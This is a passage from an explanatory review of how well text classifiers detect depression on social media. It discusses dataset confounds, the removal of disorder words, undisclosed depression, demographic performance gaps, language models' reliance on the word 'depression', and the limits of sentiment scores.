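Sadness changed most, with more than half of the depressed users' extra sadness disappearing when the 17 forums were removed. People are likely to use sad words in those forums because of the subject. The use of "I", focus on the present, and the analytic and authentic scores also changed clearly. The changes in negative emotion and anxiety are less certain because the intervals for the two versions touch or overlap. Anger and positive emotion barely distinguished the groups in either version.

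Every gap in the table narrowed but remained. Outside the depression forums, depressed users still wrote more about themselves, and they wrote less formally and less confidently. A classifier that must rely on these signs instead of the obvious vocabulary is likely to flag more healthy people who write in a personal style.

### How far the experiment imitates silence

Wolohan and colleagues removed whole forums but kept mentions of depression in the rest, so a post in r/AskReddit about starting an antidepressant would stay in the data. This may matter a good deal, because therapy and medication terms such as "therapist", "Prozac" and "Zoloft" were the largest group among the words that best distinguished depressed users. Such talk also spreads well beyond support forums. In *SMHD*, a large Reddit dataset, Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues (2018) found that people with a stated diagnosis were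 more likely than controls to use words such as "depressed" in almost every forum, even r/politics. The F1 of 0.681 therefore probably overstates how well the classifier would work on people who never mention depression.

The deletion also excluded 623 depressed users (13%) who no longer had enough text, compared with six controls. They wrote little outside the depression forums, so a program without access to those forums would have almost no text to classify. Counting them as misses would lower the retrained model's recall from about 60% to 53%. A shortage of text doesn't explain the lower scores of the users who remained, because the average depressed user had about 11,200 words in the restricted data, compared with 11,300 in the full data.

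Everyone in the depressed group had asked for help in a public forum, though under a pseudonym. Wolohan and colleagues acknowledge that people with strong self-stigma may behave differently. Someone who posts in r/depression may be frank elsewhere too, for example about a divorce or a lost job, and a classifier could use that frankness even after the posts about depression are removed.

The groups also differed in ways that have little to do with depression or how openly people discuss it. Depressed users' distinctive words included names from games and manga, and terms from r/NoFap, a mostly male community for people trying to give up pornography. The researchers suggest that heavy pornography use may itself be linked to depression, but a classifier that learns one community's slang will be of little use on people who have never visited it. Choosing control users with the same interests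 would reduce this problem, and the makers of some larger datasets have tried to do that.

### Datasets that leave the subject out

In three large Reddit collections, researchers identified ill users by a stated diagnosis and removed mental health posts before anyone trained a classifier.

| Dataset | Diagnosed users | Controls | Best F1 for depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSDD (2017) | 9,210 with depression | 107,274 | 0.65 |
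| SMHD (2018) | 20,406 with one or more of nine conditions | 335,952 | 0.54 |
| MindSET (2025) | 6,530 with depression, plus six other groups | 170,611 | 0.86, on equal classes |

In *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums*, Yates, Cohan and Goharian (2017) had three lay annotators read each stated diagnosis for the RSDD dataset. They kept a user if at least two annotators judged the claim to be real. The rejected statements were mostly hypotheticals, denials and quotations of someone else. They then deleted every post by a diagnosed user that appeared in a mental health forum or contained a depression term. They accepted only controls who had no such posts.

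This rule is stricter than withholding forums because it also removes remarks about depression in threads on other topics, such as football. It also prevents the classifier from using the word "therapist" as a shortcut, if that word is on the list.

Yates and colleagues also matched people by interest. They calculated what share of each user's posts went to each forum, and gave every diagnosed user the 12 controls with the most similar pattern and nearly the same number of posts. They measured similarity with the Hellinger distance:

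*H*(*p*, *q*) = √(1 − Σ √(*pᵢqᵢ*))

Here *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the proportions of the two users' posts that are in forum *i*. The distance is 0 if both users divide their posts among forums in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no forum in common. A user who posts half the time about gaming and half about cooking is at a distance of 0.71 from one who splits their posts equally between gaming and football.

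The best classifier was a neural network that processed up to 1,500 randomly chosen posts per user. It reached a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.57, so it missed 43% of the diagnosed users. On the validation data, F1 rose from 0.53 with 400 random posts to 0.65 with 1,500. Once the explicit statements are gone, the remaining signs are weak, so a classifier has to combine them across many posts. The phrases that counted most in eight correctly flagged users included "my whole", "sometimes i" and "i'm so sorry". Yates and colleagues suggest that these often belong to negative remarks, which is plausible, but "my whole" could just as well come from a post about a family holiday.

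A support vector machine with word counts, LIWC measures and an emotion dictionary had an F1 of only 0.44 on RSDD, compared with 0.681 for a similar model in the experiment with 17 forums. The gap could be due to RSDD's mix of users rather than its stricter deletion of posts. RSDD has almost 12 controls for every diagnosed user, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. A classifier that found 60% of depressed users and flagged 10% of controls, roughly the rates in the 17-forum experiment, would have an F1 of about 0.43 on RSDD.

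SMHD extends the method to nine conditions. Cohan and colleagues deleted all posts in mental health forums, as well as posts elsewhere that named a condition or used general terms such as "diagnosis", "mental illness" or "suffering from". They warn that their lists may be incomplete. They matched controls to diagnosed users more loosely than in RSDD, requiring only one forum in common and between half and twice as many posts as the diagnosed user.

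The best F1 for depression was 0.54, from a small neural network that missed 55% of the diagnosed users. Logistic regression had a higher precision, 0.85, but missed 71%. Missing that many is a poor result for screening, which is meant to find people with depression.

The language differences in SMHD were also small. Depressed users used first-person singular pronouns more than controls did, by 0.23 standard deviations. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a random depressed user would use these pronouns more often than a random control about 56% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in their use of sadness words. In the 17-forum experiment, nearly half of the sadness gap remained, and some of it may have come from posts about mental health in other forums, which SMHD's word list would have caught. This is only a guess, because the two datasets also differ in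 other ways.

Post length is another clue that remains in SMHD, where depressed users' posts averaged 45 tokens and those of controls averaged 26. A classifier can use that difference regardless of what the posts are about, unless researchers shorten all posts to the same length. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) warn that several such confounding factors can lead researchers to overestimate performance. They also found that classifiers performed substantially worse on a platform other than the one they were trained on.

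Most of the large improvement in scores on MindSET may come from an easier test. For *MindSET*, Mankarious, Zirikly and colleagues (2025) collected posts from 2018 to 2024, partly because the archive behind the older datasets is no longer available. They followed SMHD's exclusion rules with a longer list of forums, and removed duplicates, sexual content and text in other languages. A support vector machine then reached an F1 of 0.86 for depression, with precision of 0.88 and recall of 0.83.

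The researchers sampled equal numbers of depressed users and controls for that test. Its error rates imply that the classifier flagged about 11% of controls. With nine controls per depressed user, the same classifier at the same cutoff would have a precision of about 0.45 and an F1 of about 0.58, close to SMHD's 0.54.

MindSET's controls may also be easier to tell apart from the depressed users. Mankarious and colleagues describe matching the two groups on number of posts but not on forums. The depressed users' analytic scores were almost one standard deviation below those of controls, a far larger gap than any in SMHD. The researchers attribute their classifiers' higher scores to cleaner data, which may be part of the reason. But the two groups can still have different hobbies after mental health posts are removed, and people who discuss different things also write differently.

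### Masking words and deleting sentences

Two studies from 2026 hid only the telltale words in posts or transcripts. In the one on anxiety, *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, Utsa (2026) trained a logistic regression on 286,994 Reddit posts, half from anxiety forums and half from general ones such as r/AskReddit. Disorder terms appeared in 71.9% of the anxiety posts and 0.7% of the others. Utsa replaced these terms, along with drug and forum names, with a neutral marker in both training and test data. F1 fell only slightly, from 0.893 to 0.887.

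Utsa correctly concludes that the classifier does not depend on keywords, but this follows from the design. The model had 13 features: six sentiment scores, two counts of first-person pronouns, and five measures of form such as post length and punctuation. None counts the word "anxiety", so the classifier could not have used it as a shortcut. Masking could affect the classifier only indirectly, for example by changing the sentiment score or the average word length. A version with no sentiment features lost the same 0.6 points.

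The masking also left the difference between the forums in place. Anxiety posts contained 6.8 first-person pronouns per 100 words, compared with 3.2 in the general forums, and a model using only the two pronoun features still reached an F1 of 0.87. Anxious people may well focus on themselves more, but so does anyone who describes a personal problem in a support forum. The errors fit the explanation that the classifier was detecting personal problems rather than anxiety. It flagged a control post by someone annoyed at their own procrastination, and it missed a post from r/socialanxiety that complained about group projects in general terms. Utsa acknowledges that differences in topic may remain after masking.

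The other study, *DepressionAgent* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), used a system that could in principle rely on what people said. Several copies of a large language model assessed video blogs from their transcripts, sound and pictures, without any training on depression labels. The researchers first removed depression-related words from the transcripts, then removed every sentence containing one.

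| Transcript | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.927 | 0.937 | 0.932 |
| Words removed | 0.930 | 0.890 | 0.909 |
| Sentences removed | 0.929 | 0.827 | 0.875 |

Performance fell almost entirely because the system missed more at-risk speakers. The percentages correspond to 31 missed videos out of 490 with the original transcripts, 54 without the words and 85 without the sentences. False alarms fell slightly, from 36 to 31 among the other 395 videos. When explicit statements are missing, the system tends to classify the speaker as not at risk, which is a problem when the goal is to find people who don't make such statements.

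Even the larger loss may be an underestimate. Zhu and colleagues changed only the transcripts, so the model still received the original soundtrack, in which the speaker says the missing words aloud. The part of the system that handled sound had instructions to describe how people spoke, not what they said, but nothing prevented it from detecting the words. The recordings also contained other evidence, and the system had an F1 of 0.55 with sound and pictures alone.

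### Why the methods give different answers

Someone might write, "I've been depressed since the divorce and can't get out of bed. My sister does the school run now." How much of this post a classifier still receives depends on the removal method and, for some methods, on where the person posted it.

| Method | Left over if posted in r/depression | Left over if posted in r/Parenting |
|---|---|---|
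| Mask the word | Everything except "depressed" | Everything except "depressed" |
| Remove the sentence | The sentence about the sister | The sentence about the sister |
| Withhold depression forums | Nothing | Everything |
| Remove posts by forum and by term, as in RSDD | Nothing | Nothing |

Masking the word changes the least. The phrase "can't get out of bed" is still there, and a language model can easily predict the missing word. If the researcher replaces the word with a visible marker, a classifier that counts words can learn to use the marker instead. In Utsa's data, a marker for disorder terms would appear in about 72% of anxiety posts and under 1% of other posts, so it would be as good a shortcut as the words it replaced. Utsa's classifier avoided this problem only because it didn't count words.

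Removing the whole sentence also removes the context, which is probably why it lowered DepressionAgent's F1 score by more than twice as many points as removing only the words. Withholding posts from forums such as r/depression can remove even more from someone who writes mainly there, but it removes nothing from someone who says the same things in r/Parenting.

The losses also depend on whether the researchers retrained the classifier. A retrained model can learn to rely on the remaining signs, so the result shows how much information the remaining text contains. Testing an unchanged model shows how much it relied on the deleted text, which is the relevant measure for a classifier already in use. In the 17-forum experiment, the loss was 8.1 points without retraining and 4.8 with it.

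None of these losses cleanly measures how much a classifier relied on shortcuts. Being unable to get out of bed may be a symptom of depression, and a classifier would be right to use it. Deleting the sentence removes that evidence along with the giveaway word, so part of the loss comes from losing real signs of illness. Another part may come from having less text to work with, which researchers could estimate by deleting the same number of sentences at random and comparing the results. To separate symptoms from shortcuts, they would also need to delete sentences that mention depression without describing any symptom, such as "My brother has depression", and see whether the scores fell by as much.

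## Can a classifier find depression that the writer does not mention?

Classifiers can sometimes detect depression that a writer doesn't mention if the writer describes symptoms or distress in other words, but they miss a much larger share of these posts than of posts that name depression. In a 2025 test on difficult tweets, a language model missed 10% of the depressed tweets that contained a word such as "depressed" and 33% of those that didn't. A classifier can't detect depression in a person whose posts show no sign of it.

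Deleting posts about depression, as Wolohan and colleagues did, only imitates such silence, because their depressed users had all sought help in public.

### Hiding it, not knowing it, and saying it indirectly

People leave depression out of their posts for different reasons, and the reason affects how much evidence remains.

People who hide their depression know or suspect that something is wrong, but they post about work, football or a new camera, perhaps in a brighter tone than they feel. Depression may show least in such posts. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* linked depressive symptoms to the language young adults used in stories about bad experiences, but not in stories about good ones. A person who shares only good news therefore leaves out the more informative stories.

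Depressed people who post mostly about a hobby are hard to identify for the same reason as the schizophrenia patient who wrote mostly about travel. *Heterogeneous Subgraph Network with Prompt Learning for Interpretable Depression Detection* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that compares Twitter users by their topics, behaviour and connections. It classified some depressed photography enthusiasts as healthy. Few of the people who posted heavily about photography were depressed, and those few posted much the same things as the others. The researchers hope that a different training method will make the model more sensitive to such groups. That could work only if depressed photographers write about photography slightly differently. The classifier also misjudged people who posted little, both depressed and healthy.

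Someone who doesn't know that they are depressed has no reason to hide the signs. They may complain about bad sleep, tiredness or a row with a colleague, and blame the job. Their posts can contain symptoms, but they won't mention therapy or other treatment that the writer has never had. Healthy people also sleep badly and hate their jobs, so a classifier would have to detect that the complaints keep coming back over weeks.

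When a writer doesn't mention depression, a classifier has the most evidence to work with if the post expresses it indirectly. The writer may use irony, a metaphor or a song lyric, or may describe not having opened the curtains since Sunday. A friend would probably understand, but a program that counts words might not.

The same person can do all of this at different times, or hide the illness from friends while telling strangers about it.

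### Who conceals, and where they go instead

In *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, a letter about racial differences in depressive language, De Freitas (2024) argues that many people keep their true feelings off social media because they fear judgement. He cites a 2006 paper on stigma and help-seeking by Barney, Griffiths and colleagues to support the claim that many adults still consider it taboo to disclose a mental illness. That makes concealment likely, but attitudes to disclosure don't show how many depressed people keep their depression out of their posts.

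Behavioural evidence comes from throwaways, temporary Reddit accounts that people create so that nobody can connect a post with their usual username. Pavalanathan and De Choudhury (2015), in *Identity Management and Mental Health Discourse in Social Media*, collected posts from 20-odd mental health forums and a set of unrelated forums between November 2013 and March 2014. They identified throwaways by usernames containing strings such as "throwaway" and by posts in which the writer mentioned using one.

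| Forums | Posts | From throwaway accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 32,509 | 2,552 | 7.85% |
| Unrelated topics | 21,842 | 299 | 1.37% |

The share was almost six times as high in the mental health forums. The true shares are probably higher in both rows because people can open a second account under an ordinary name and never mention it. Among the posters who explained why they used a second account, one wrote that a girlfriend knew their regular account, and another was not yet comfortable being open about antidepressants.

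People using throwaway accounts wrote more frankly than people using regular accounts in the same forums. Their posts were about 31% longer and contained more negations and slightly more uses of "I". But health words made up only 1.38% of their words, compared with 1.55% for regular accounts. Pavalanathan and De Choudhury suggest that the writers may have been hiding their illness or struggling to accept it. Both explanations are guesses, and the difference in health words is small.

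Candid posts from throwaway accounts do little to help a classifier that works on whole posting histories. Most people use a throwaway only once, so the account has no other posts, and researchers who require a minimum amount of text will discard it. They may then use the writer's main account, which has years of posts, as a healthy control because the writer has never mentioned mental health there.

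Throwaways also cover only people who are willing to tell somebody. A person with strong self-stigma might not write the post under any name.

### Why silent people are almost absent from the data

Nearly every method of labelling people as depressed requires them to show it first. Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, acknowledge that two widely used Twitter datasets probably over-represent people who are vocal about their depression and may include people who are silent about theirs as controls.

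A classifier can miss many depressed people who don't mention their depression, and a study whose depressed group leaves them out won't count those misses. In an invented example, 40 of 100 depressed people write openly about their depression, and a classifier finds 80% of them but only 10% of the other 60. It finds 32 + 6 = 38 people, a recall of 0.38. A researcher whose depressed group contained only the open writers would report a recall of 0.80. If any of the other six people the classifier found were among the controls, they would be counted as false alarms.

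Questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 are the main way to identify depression in people who have never posted about it, including those who have never suspected they have it. But participants must answer honestly and agree to share their posts, and people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse. No text classifier can detect depression in someone who doesn't post at all.

### The months before anyone names it

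Researchers can get a little closer to undisclosed depression by reading what people wrote before they disclosed it. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*, did this for eight conditions on Reddit. For each user, they removed one post that stated a diagnosis and arranged the other posts by the number of days before or after it. The final group had 739 users and 89,605 posts, and 63 of the users had stated a diagnosis of depression.

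Ma and colleagues searched the posts for phrases in five categories of depression, including low mood, self-devaluation and thoughts of self-harm. A post's score was the share of these categories with at least one match. Among the depressed users, the average score was highest in the 30 days before disclosure, at 0.028. That is an average of 0.14 matched categories per post (0.028 × 5), so at most about one post in seven contained any of the phrases. When the average score was lowest in the preceding year, at most about one post in 33 did.

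Even people who were about to announce a diagnosis mostly wrote about other things. The rise before disclosure is also uncertain. When the researchers compared each user's final month before disclosure with that user's posts from six to twelve months before it, they found no significant increase for any of the eight conditions. With so few depressed users, the test could easily have missed a real increase. For depression, phrases about self-harm were most common in the month after disclosure, at 6.3% of posts, compared with 2.6% or less in any earlier period. If that pattern holds in larger groups, some of the clearest warning signs become most common only after the person has disclosed the diagnosis.

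Some difficulties seemed absent from the posts only because the word lists missed them. When two human coders read a sample of posts from across the conditions, the lists detected only 37% of the difficulties that both coders saw. The sample was not representative, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole collection, but it shows how much a list of phrases can overlook. Ma and colleagues warn against treating a lack of digital evidence as a lack of distress. Other users' reactions could not substitute for the missing language. For depression, none of the 45 correlations between the language measures and Reddit's scores, upvote ratios or comment counts remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

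*Classifying Social Media Users Before and After Depression Diagnosis* (Alhamed, Ive and Specia, 2024) covers a longer period, the three years before and the three years after diagnosis. The researchers collected about 1.97 million tweets from 120 Twitter users who had stated the month and year of their diagnosis. LIWC scores changed little. Positive emotion fell slightly and attention to the past rose slightly, but the researchers judged the differences too small to tell the two periods apart.

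That could mean that dictionary counts are too crude, or that many of these people were already depressed before the diagnosis, since people usually fall ill before they see a doctor. The study has no healthy comparison group, so it can't separate these explanations. The users did clearly change how they posted, with fewer original tweets and many more replies, which often contained personal disclosures. A program that reads only original posts would miss those disclosures.

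The researchers then grouped the tweets by week and trained classifiers to tell whether a week came before or after the diagnosis. Two older methods, a support vector machine and a random forest, reached an accuracy of 60% at best. BERT and two related models reached 90% to 98%.

Those high scores are weak evidence that the models recognised depression. Alhamed and colleagues report fivefold cross-validation without saying whether they kept all of a person's weeks in the same fold. If they didn't, a model could learn what a particular user was writing about in a particular year. A model could also use clues to the date. For anyone diagnosed after March 2017, the three years after diagnosis run into the Covid-19 pandemic, so "lockdown" would be a nearly perfect sign of the later period.

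The same study tested whether early language models could tell from a week's tweets if the writer was depressed. GPT-3 was right 51% of the time and Google's Bard 46%, when "depressed" was counted as the correct answer for every week after the diagnosis and for no week before it. That scoring is harsh, because people can be depressed before they are diagnosed and recover afterwards. GPT-3.5 refused to answer on the grounds that it couldn't be certain without more information about the writer, which seems reasonable.

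### The same illness in different words

People who don't hide their depression may still express it in ways a classifier hasn't learned. Aguirre and colleagues trained classifiers on two Twitter datasets, of 950 and 2,800 users, and compared their performance by gender and race. In the smaller dataset, F1 was 0.77 for white women and 0.41 for women of colour. In the larger one, it was 0.83 for white men and 0.45 for men of colour.

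The gaps between groups are large, but the lowest-scoring group differs between the two datasets. Women of colour had the lowest score in the smaller dataset and the highest, 0.91, in the larger one. A consistent difference in how they write about depression wouldn't produce that reversal, so small numbers probably explain a good part of it. The smaller dataset's training portion contained no Hispanic men. The researchers also had to infer each user's race and gender from the words in their tweets, using programs that were right a little over 80% of the time, although they kept only the confident guesses.

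More balanced data helped only partly. When Aguirre and colleagues rebuilt the larger dataset to match American estimates of how common depression is in each group, F1 for men of colour rose to about 0.55, but scores for white men and women fell to about 0.75. In the smaller dataset, errors remained more common among people of colour even when each group supplied the same number of training examples. One possible reason is that depressed users generally use "I" and "we" more than controls, but the researchers saw no such difference among people of colour in the smaller dataset or among men of colour in the larger one.

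In a follow-up, *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics* (Aguirre and Dredze, 2021) used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, to examine the subject matter of posts in the same two datasets. Negative talk about weight and eating was a leading topic among depressed women but not among depressed white men. Among depressed men of colour, the boy band One Direction was a prominent topic, but mental health was not. Aguirre and Dredze attribute this to the tiny size of that group, which seems right. Pop fandom was also common among the users whom the models misclassified, so the classifiers had apparently learned something about fans in the early 2010s and applied it to everyone.

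The best evidence on race comes from *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024), a study of 868 American Facebook users, half Black and half White, matched on age and gender. The participants reported their race, completed the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and shared their status updates. The questionnaire supplied the label, so a person could count as depressed without mentioning depression online.

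White participants used "I" more as the severity of depression rose, but Black participants didn't, although they used "I" more overall. Five of the 23 negative topics that tracked depression in the whole sample, including self-criticism, worthlessness and despair, did so only among White participants. Rai and colleagues then trained models to predict PHQ-9 scores and measured the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

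| Model | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Word and topic features, trained on White participants | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Word and topic features, trained on Black participants | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| BERT features, trained on White participants | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| BERT features, trained on Black participants | 0.161 | 0.058 |

The best model's predictions accounted for about 15% of the variation in White participants' depression scores and less than 2% in Black participants' (the squared correlations). Training on Black participants' language did not help, so a shortage of such data can't fully explain the gap.

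Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in the language of Black individuals, or that it may show in features they didn't measure, such as tone of voice. Two replies dispute the first suggestion. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, considers it premature because the researchers used BERT only to turn text into numbers and never fine-tuned it for the task. He also finds it odd that the models trained on Black participants did better on White participants, since a model normally does best on people like those it was trained on. He says Rai and colleagues' paper leaves out details needed to explain this result.

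The odd result may be due to chance. With 434 people in each group, correlations of 0.204 and 0.126 are not significantly different on a standard test. The gap between 0.392 and 0.132 is far too large to be explained by chance. Wang's point about fine-tuning is stronger, although a better model would have to improve a lot to close that gap.

De Freitas suggests that people who already face discrimination may hide a mental illness on Facebook because it is public and they have more to lose by admitting to it there. They may discuss it only in conversations, text messages, therapy or with a chatbot such as ChatGPT, in which case the signs would exist but not in their posts. Nobody in this exchange tested that explanation, which would require private and public text from the same people. If De Freitas is right, better models of public posts will do little for the people with the most reason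 to be careful.

### Language models and the word "depression"

Large language models should be better than word counts at detecting depression that is expressed indirectly, because they can connect a detail such as unopened curtains with low mood. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection*, tested how much these models still rely on obvious words. They took 3,132 tweets from an existing collection, half labelled depressed and half not, and kept only those whose original annotators had been confident of the label. They then split the tweets by whether they contained "depressed", "depression" or a similar word.

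| | Depression word present | Depression word absent |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed tweets | 73.2% | 26.8% |
| Non-depressed tweets | 21.9% | 78.1% |

A rule that labels a tweet "depressed" whenever it contains such a word would correctly label about 76% of these tweets. The five language models, all small open models from 2024, scored between 78% and 87%, so the weakest was barely better than a word search.

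Like the rule, they raised more false alarms when a depression word was present and missed more depressed tweets when it was absent, even though the prompt included a solved example in which "depression" referred to somebody else. Three older models adapted to mental health text had the same tendency and did much worse overall, labelling most of the non-depressed tweets as depressed.

The test probably understates how hard it is to classify indirect language. The researchers excluded tweets that left the annotators unsure, which likely included many of the vaguest ones. Low mood also appeared in 92% of the depressed tweets, while no other PHQ-9 symptom appeared in more than 27%, so a tweet by someone who has lost interest in everything but doesn't sound sad would be unusual in this data.

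Shao and colleagues then tried to improve one of the models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They had asked every model eleven questions about each tweet: whether the writer was describing their own state, whether each of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms was present, and whether the tweet indicated depression. The training material came from the 1,963 tweets for which at least one model had answered all eleven questions correctly and at least one had not.

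In supervised fine-tuning, Llama learned to imitate the correct responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used pairs of correct and incorrect responses to the same tweet, and trained Llama to make the correct one more probable relative to the other. The researchers tested the trained models on the 1,082 hardest tweets, for which none of the five models had answered all eleven questions correctly. The ranges below cover two slightly different sets of training responses.

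| Version of Llama | Misses, word present | Misses, word absent | False alarms, word present | False alarms, word absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 10% | 33% | 56% | 32% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5% | 34–39% | 47–54% | 13–22% |
| DPO | 8% | 51–52% | 41–42% | 6% |

After tuning with DPO, the model missed about half of the depressed tweets that didn't contain a depression word, compared with a third before. DPO was still the best method by the usual summary. It raised the score for detecting depression from 75.0 to between 81.7 and 83.5 and reduced false alarms in both groups of tweets.

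The choice of training tweets may have contributed. Shao and colleagues observed that whether the keyword matched the label affected which tweets the models answered correctly. Llama was trained on tweets that at least one model had already answered correctly, so it would have had plenty of practice labeling tweets without a depression word as harmless, and less practice recognizing the ones that do show depression. Shao and colleagues did not test this explanation. Anyone who tunes a model for screening could detect the problem by reporting misses separately for posts with and without a depression word.

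No one seems to have published a comparable test of the frontier models of 2026. They are far more capable than the small models in this experiment and may well handle implied symptoms better, so the 33% and 52% may not apply to them. But interpreting posts better would still not help a model detect depression in a photographer who writes only about lenses.

### How much can a model read between the lines?

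A model may also find hidden distress where there is none. Chen and colleagues give "It has been rainy and very wet for several days" as an example of a tweet with an implicit psychological meaning, but the writer might only be describing the weather.

To detect such meanings, the researchers had a language model fill in a depression questionnaire from each user's tweets, choosing "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always" for each symptom. The answers separated the depressed and healthy groups well, and the researchers took this as proof that the method captured symptoms. But in the published counts, the model chose "rarely" for feeling down-hearted for 2,239 of 2,522 depressed users, and "often" for 2,386 of 2,763 healthy ones. Either the table swaps the two groups or the answers don't mean what they appear to mean. A classifier can separate the groups just as well with reversed answers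 as with correct ones, so a good score doesn't show that the method captured symptoms.

Detecting implied suicidal thoughts is a related and more urgent problem. De Freitas notes that many apps respond more appropriately to an explicit statement about self-harm than to a vague one such as "I just want to suffer". *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, with 1,308 texts that hint at suicidal thoughts without stating them. A language model wrote each text by combining an association between the self and death, a negative thinking habit such as "all or nothing" thinking, and a setting such as unemployment or bullying. In one text, "staring at a blank screen" after a factory closure replaced a direct thought of death. The researchers kept a text only if two annotators agreed that it contained suicidal thoughts.

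Li and colleagues gave the texts to eight widely used language models, with and without a warning that the user might be suicidal. GPT-4 graded the replies out of 100 for qualities such as sensitivity and safe guidance, and any reply that scored below 60 counted as harmful. Li and colleagues conclude that the models had significant difficulty both recognising the hidden thoughts and responding well.

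The result is worrying for anyone who relies on a chatbot to notice a crisis, but it is only indirect evidence about depression in social media posts. A model wrote the texts under instructions to hint at suicidal thoughts, and people who want to die may write differently. A poor reply also doesn't prove that the tested model missed the hint, because it may have detected the hint and still answered badly. All 1,308 texts were supposed to be suicidal, and none came from people who were miserable about losing a factory job but not suicidal. A model that treated every unhappy message as an emergency could therefore do very well on this test.

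## Why is negative sentiment a weak sign of depression?

Negative sentiment often depends more on the topic and the writer's mood that day than on whether the writer has depression. In a comparison of 2,632 Reddit users, 27.6% of posts by depressed users had a negative tone, compared with 21.5% of posts by controls. The depressed users also wrote a larger share of positive posts. Sentiment is more informative when averaged over many posts, but it is still only a modest sign of depression.

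Some researchers still treat tone as a guide to mental health. *Predicting Human Depression with Hybrid Data Acquisition utilizing Physical Activity Sensing* (2025), a study of 33 people, interpreted mostly positive tweets as a possible sign of well-being.

### How a program scores sentiment

A sentiment score measures how positive or negative a text's wording is. The simplest programs use a lexicon, a list that gives each word a value. *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) describes a widely used lexicon program for social media. Ten people rated each of more than 9,000 words, emoticons and abbreviations from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). The researchers dropped neutral items and those on which the raters disagreed widely, leaving about 7,500. "Good" has a value of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

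VADER adjusts these values for exclamation marks, capital letters, words such as "extremely", the word "but", and negation. It then adds them up and converts the sum *S* into a score between −1 and 1:

score = *S* / √(*S*² + 15)

Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, multiply a word's value by −0.74 if a negation such as "not" or "don't" is among the three words before it. Here are the results for three invented posts:

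| Post | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Today was not good. | 1.9 × −0.74 = −1.41 | −0.34 |
| I don't think today will be good. | 1.9 | 0.44 |
| Great. Another night staring at the ceiling. | 3.1 | 0.62 |

Only the first score is right. In the second post, "don't" is five words before "good", too far away for VADER to count it, so a gloomy prediction is scored as positive. The third post is sarcastic, but VADER scores "great" by its literal meaning. VADER's code has a special entry for "yeah right", with a value of −2, but no list could cover every sarcastic remark.

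Whether a post is labelled negative also depends on the cutoff score. Hutto and Gilbert classified tweets scoring below −0.05 as negative, which would include "Today was not good". vaderSentiment's documentation page *About the Scoring* gives a typical cutoff of −0.5, which would make the same post neutral.

Researchers can train a sentiment model without a lexicon by fine-tuning a language model such as RoBERTa on posts that people have labelled negative, neutral or positive. The model returns a probability for each label, and subtracting the negative probability from the positive one gives a single score. For "I don't think today will be good", the model might return 0.80 for negative, 0.17 for neutral and 0.03 for positive, a score of −0.77. It can connect "don't" with "good" even though the words are far apart in the sentence. It may also recognise the sarcastic post if its training data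 included similar complaints.

Sarcasm is still difficult for newer models. According to *RAM-SD* (2026), large language models lead the field, but their performance depends on the wording of the prompt and they handle cultural nuance poorly. In an example from *Commander-GPT* (2025), one method took "protein pizza coming soon!" as sincere when the writer was mocking food trends. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) reports that models trained on English from countries where most people speak it natively do worse on other varieties of English, especially at detecting sarcasm.

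Most depression researchers have not explicitly dealt with even negation. Cao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media*, reviewed 47 studies and found that only 11 (23%) explicitly addressed negative words or negation. Another nine used models that take context into account, such as BERT, and the other 27 did neither. The 23% figure overstates how many studies handled negation well, because five of the 11 relied on LIWC categories, which count "not" without applying it to the next word. A Northeastern University news article about the review, *Key biases in AI models used for detecting depression on social media*, reports that 23% of the studies clearly explained how they handled "negations and sarcasm". But the review's criterion didn't cover sarcasm, so the share that dealt with both could be lower.

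### Why one threshold fails within each topic

Even a perfectly accurate sentiment score would be a poor guide to depression among posts on the same topic. In a breakup forum, almost everyone sounds unhappy, whether or not they are depressed. In a gaming forum, depressed users write about the game like everyone else, so their scores tend to be similar to those of other players.

In this invented example, a program averages each user's sentiment scores and labels anyone below 0 "depressed":

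| Forum | Group | Users | Average score | Users below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakups | Depressed | 70 | −0.43 | 67 |
| Breakups | Not depressed | 30 | −0.38 | 28 |
| Gaming | Depressed | 10 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Gaming | Not depressed | 90 | 0.37 | 6 |
| Both | Depressed | 80 | −0.34 | 68 |
| Both | Not depressed | 120 | 0.18 | 34 |

Across both forums, the program finds 85% of the depressed users and wrongly flags 28% of the others. Its accuracy is 77%, compared with 60% for labelling everyone "not depressed". But in the breakup forum, it flags 28 of the 30 people who aren't depressed, and its accuracy is 69%, slightly worse than the 70% it would get by flagging everyone. In the gaming forum, it misses nine of the ten depressed users. The threshold mostly separates the two forums, and it seems to detect depression only because most of the depressed users are in the breakup forum.

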